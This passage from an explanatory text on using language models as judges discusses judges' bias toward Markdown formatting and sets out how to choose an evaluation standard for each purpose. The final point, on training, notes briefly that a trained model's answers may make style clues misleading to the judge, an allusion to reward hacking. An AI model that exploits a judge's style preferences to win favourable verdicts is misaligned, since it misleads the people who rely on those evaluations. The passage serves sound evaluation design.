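The human standard also depends on which people and rewrites the experimenter uses. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five judges chose full Markdown much more often than two people did, so by that comparison those four overvalue formatting.

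### Choosing a standard by purpose

The experimenter should choose the standard before seeing the results and state it in the judge's instructions where possible. Feuer and colleagues call a preference explicit if it comes from the instructions and implicit if the judge brings it to the task. An explicit preference can still be wrong, but other people can see it and object.

The right standard depends on what the verdict is for:

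1. To decide whether an answer is correct, use zero effect, and include wrong answers to confirm that the judge notices errors. If direct checking is too expensive, allow a style clue only after measuring how well it predicts correctness on the kind of answers the judge will see.
2. To predict which answer users will choose, compare the judge with those users, separately for each type of task. A match shows that the judge predicts their choices, not that the choices are good.
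3. To replace a professional's review, compare the judge with experts who don't know the purpose of the experiment. Plant some known errors, so that a preference shared by the experts and the judge doesn't pass as accuracy.
4. To decide how a product should present its answers, measure whether users understand more or make fewer mistakes. If that would take too long, ask them to choose between versions that have already passed a check for correctness.
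5. To train a model, start with the standard for the model's intended use, but give style clues less weight than the current data support. Then test the judge again on the trained model's answers, because training may have made those clues misleading.
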